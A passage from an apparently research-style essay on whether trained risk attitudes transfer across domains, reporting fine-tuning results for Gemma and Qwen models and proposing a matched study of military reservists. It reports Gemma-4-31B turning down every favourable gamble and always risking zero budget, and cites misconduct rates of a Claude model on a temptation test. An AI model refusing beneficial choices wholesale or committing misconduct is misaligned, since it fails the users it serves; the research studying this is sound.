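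| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 39% | 29% → 43% | 28% → 28% | 32% → 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 54% | 37% → 54% | 39% → 33% | 45% → 55% |

For the two Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to GPU hours but much less to lives. The weaker transfer to lives may be consistent with the constitution, under which the agent should be cautious with its own resources but follow users' preferences about theirs. Gemma-4-31B may have learned this limit, while Gemma-4-12B may have wrongly applied its own caution to a user's money. Training a model on a constitution that also covers lives would help show whether the weaker transfer reflects this limit or a failure to generalize.

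The tests also needed an assumption about units. The constitution sets α per dollar, but the tests apply the same value, 0.01, to each GPU hour and each life. If a GPU hour is worth $2, the same attitude to risk in dollars implies an α of 0.02 per hour, and a 50% chance of 100 hours is worth about 28 hours for certain instead of 38. So even an exact formula doesn't determine the right choice in a new domain until someone sets an exchange rate between dollars and the new unit.

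Gemma-4-31B's caution was also cruder than its high scores suggest. It made the right choice every time when Dhoot and colleagues embedded the decision in a longer task, had the model act through a software tool, or described the odds in words. But it always answered zero when they asked how much of a budget to risk, and it turned down every favourable gamble when they tested whether it would accept them. It seems to have learned to avoid gambles in these formats, even though accepting them would often be right under the utility function.

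The trained Qwen models accepted 97% and 98% of the same favourable gambles, although they had improved much less on the menus. This may be because the menu tests required answers without explanations of the calculations, while the constitution required models to write out the calculation first. The other tests did not include the instruction to be brief.

Training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined, on average, to choose immediate rewards. With its best constitution, Qwen3.8-27B went from 33% to 78% on this measure. But training it on an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection, also raised the figure, to 53%. Some of the change therefore seems to come from character training in general, so studies of attribute transfer need to include an unrelated character as a control.

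Training on near-copies of a test may be a poor way to teach a broad disposition. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in a misconduct test. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values. But training on such near-copies did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

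Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these did as well on the test as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model did better on a separate assessment. This is encouraging for transfer because the model learned from advising someone else and then acted on its own behalf. But Kutasov and colleagues were teaching good conduct in general, which much of Claude's other training presumably supports. A preference for treating one's own military unit first may not transfer as easily.

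Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Because this is a broad judgement about training, an engineer would still have to test a particular attribute in each domain where the system will be used.

### Testing one attribute in all four domains

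A good test would give the same people matching decisions to make in every domain. Military reservists who work as civilian nurses, paramedics or doctors would be suitable participants, because all four settings would make sense to them. Suppose researchers recruit 800 of them and measure risk aversion, defined as a dislike of variance. Each probe has six people or items at risk, and the participant decides whether the six share one fate or have separate ones.

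| Domain | People at risk | Goods or money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Six patients in one ambulance or six | Six boxes of a drug in one freezer or six |
| Disaster | Six flood victims in one boat or six | Six food parcels in one truck or six |
| Military | Six wounded soldiers in one vehicle or six | Six crates of fuel in one convoy or six |
| Everyday | Six relatives in one car or six | $600 lent to one friend or $100 each to six |

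Each person or item starts with a 50% chance under both options. The researchers then lower the chance under the separate option until the participant switches. Someone who still prefers separate boats at 42%, but no lower, is giving up 0.48 of 3 expected survivors, or 16%, to reduce the variance. This percentage can be the score in every domain. Researchers still have to stipulate that giving up 16% of survivors and giving up 16% of a loan show the same level of the attribute, but the stipulation is explicit and they can check it with tests of measurement invariance.

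Including probes about both people and goods helps separate the effect of the domain from the effect of what is at stake. If caution about soldiers predicts caution about relatives but not about fuel, the important boundary is between lives and goods rather than between military and everyday decisions. The probes should state the odds, check that participants understand them and avoid situations where orders or protocols determine the choice. Participants should answer fairness probes, complete a practical exercise in each domain and take an equivalent test three months later to check that their answers are stable.

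The researchers could use 600 participants to estimate the links between domains and reserve another 200 to test predictions fixed in advance. With 600 people, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.56. For the other 200, they would predict each person's loan decisions from their military scores. They would then compare the errors with those from two other methods, one that predicts the average loan decision for everyone and one that uses each person's answers to a dozen separate questions about loans.

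Researchers could give language models the same probes. They would train each of several copies of a model on a single domain, train another copy on an unrelated character, and test every copy in all four domains. They would also test the instruction with and without its military wording, and compare the models' choices with those of individual reservists.

If military scores predicted the reservists' loans nearly as well as a dozen loan questions did, the engineer could use the results to convert a medic's triage score into advice about her friend's $1,000. If the loan questions did much better, he should ask her about loans instead.
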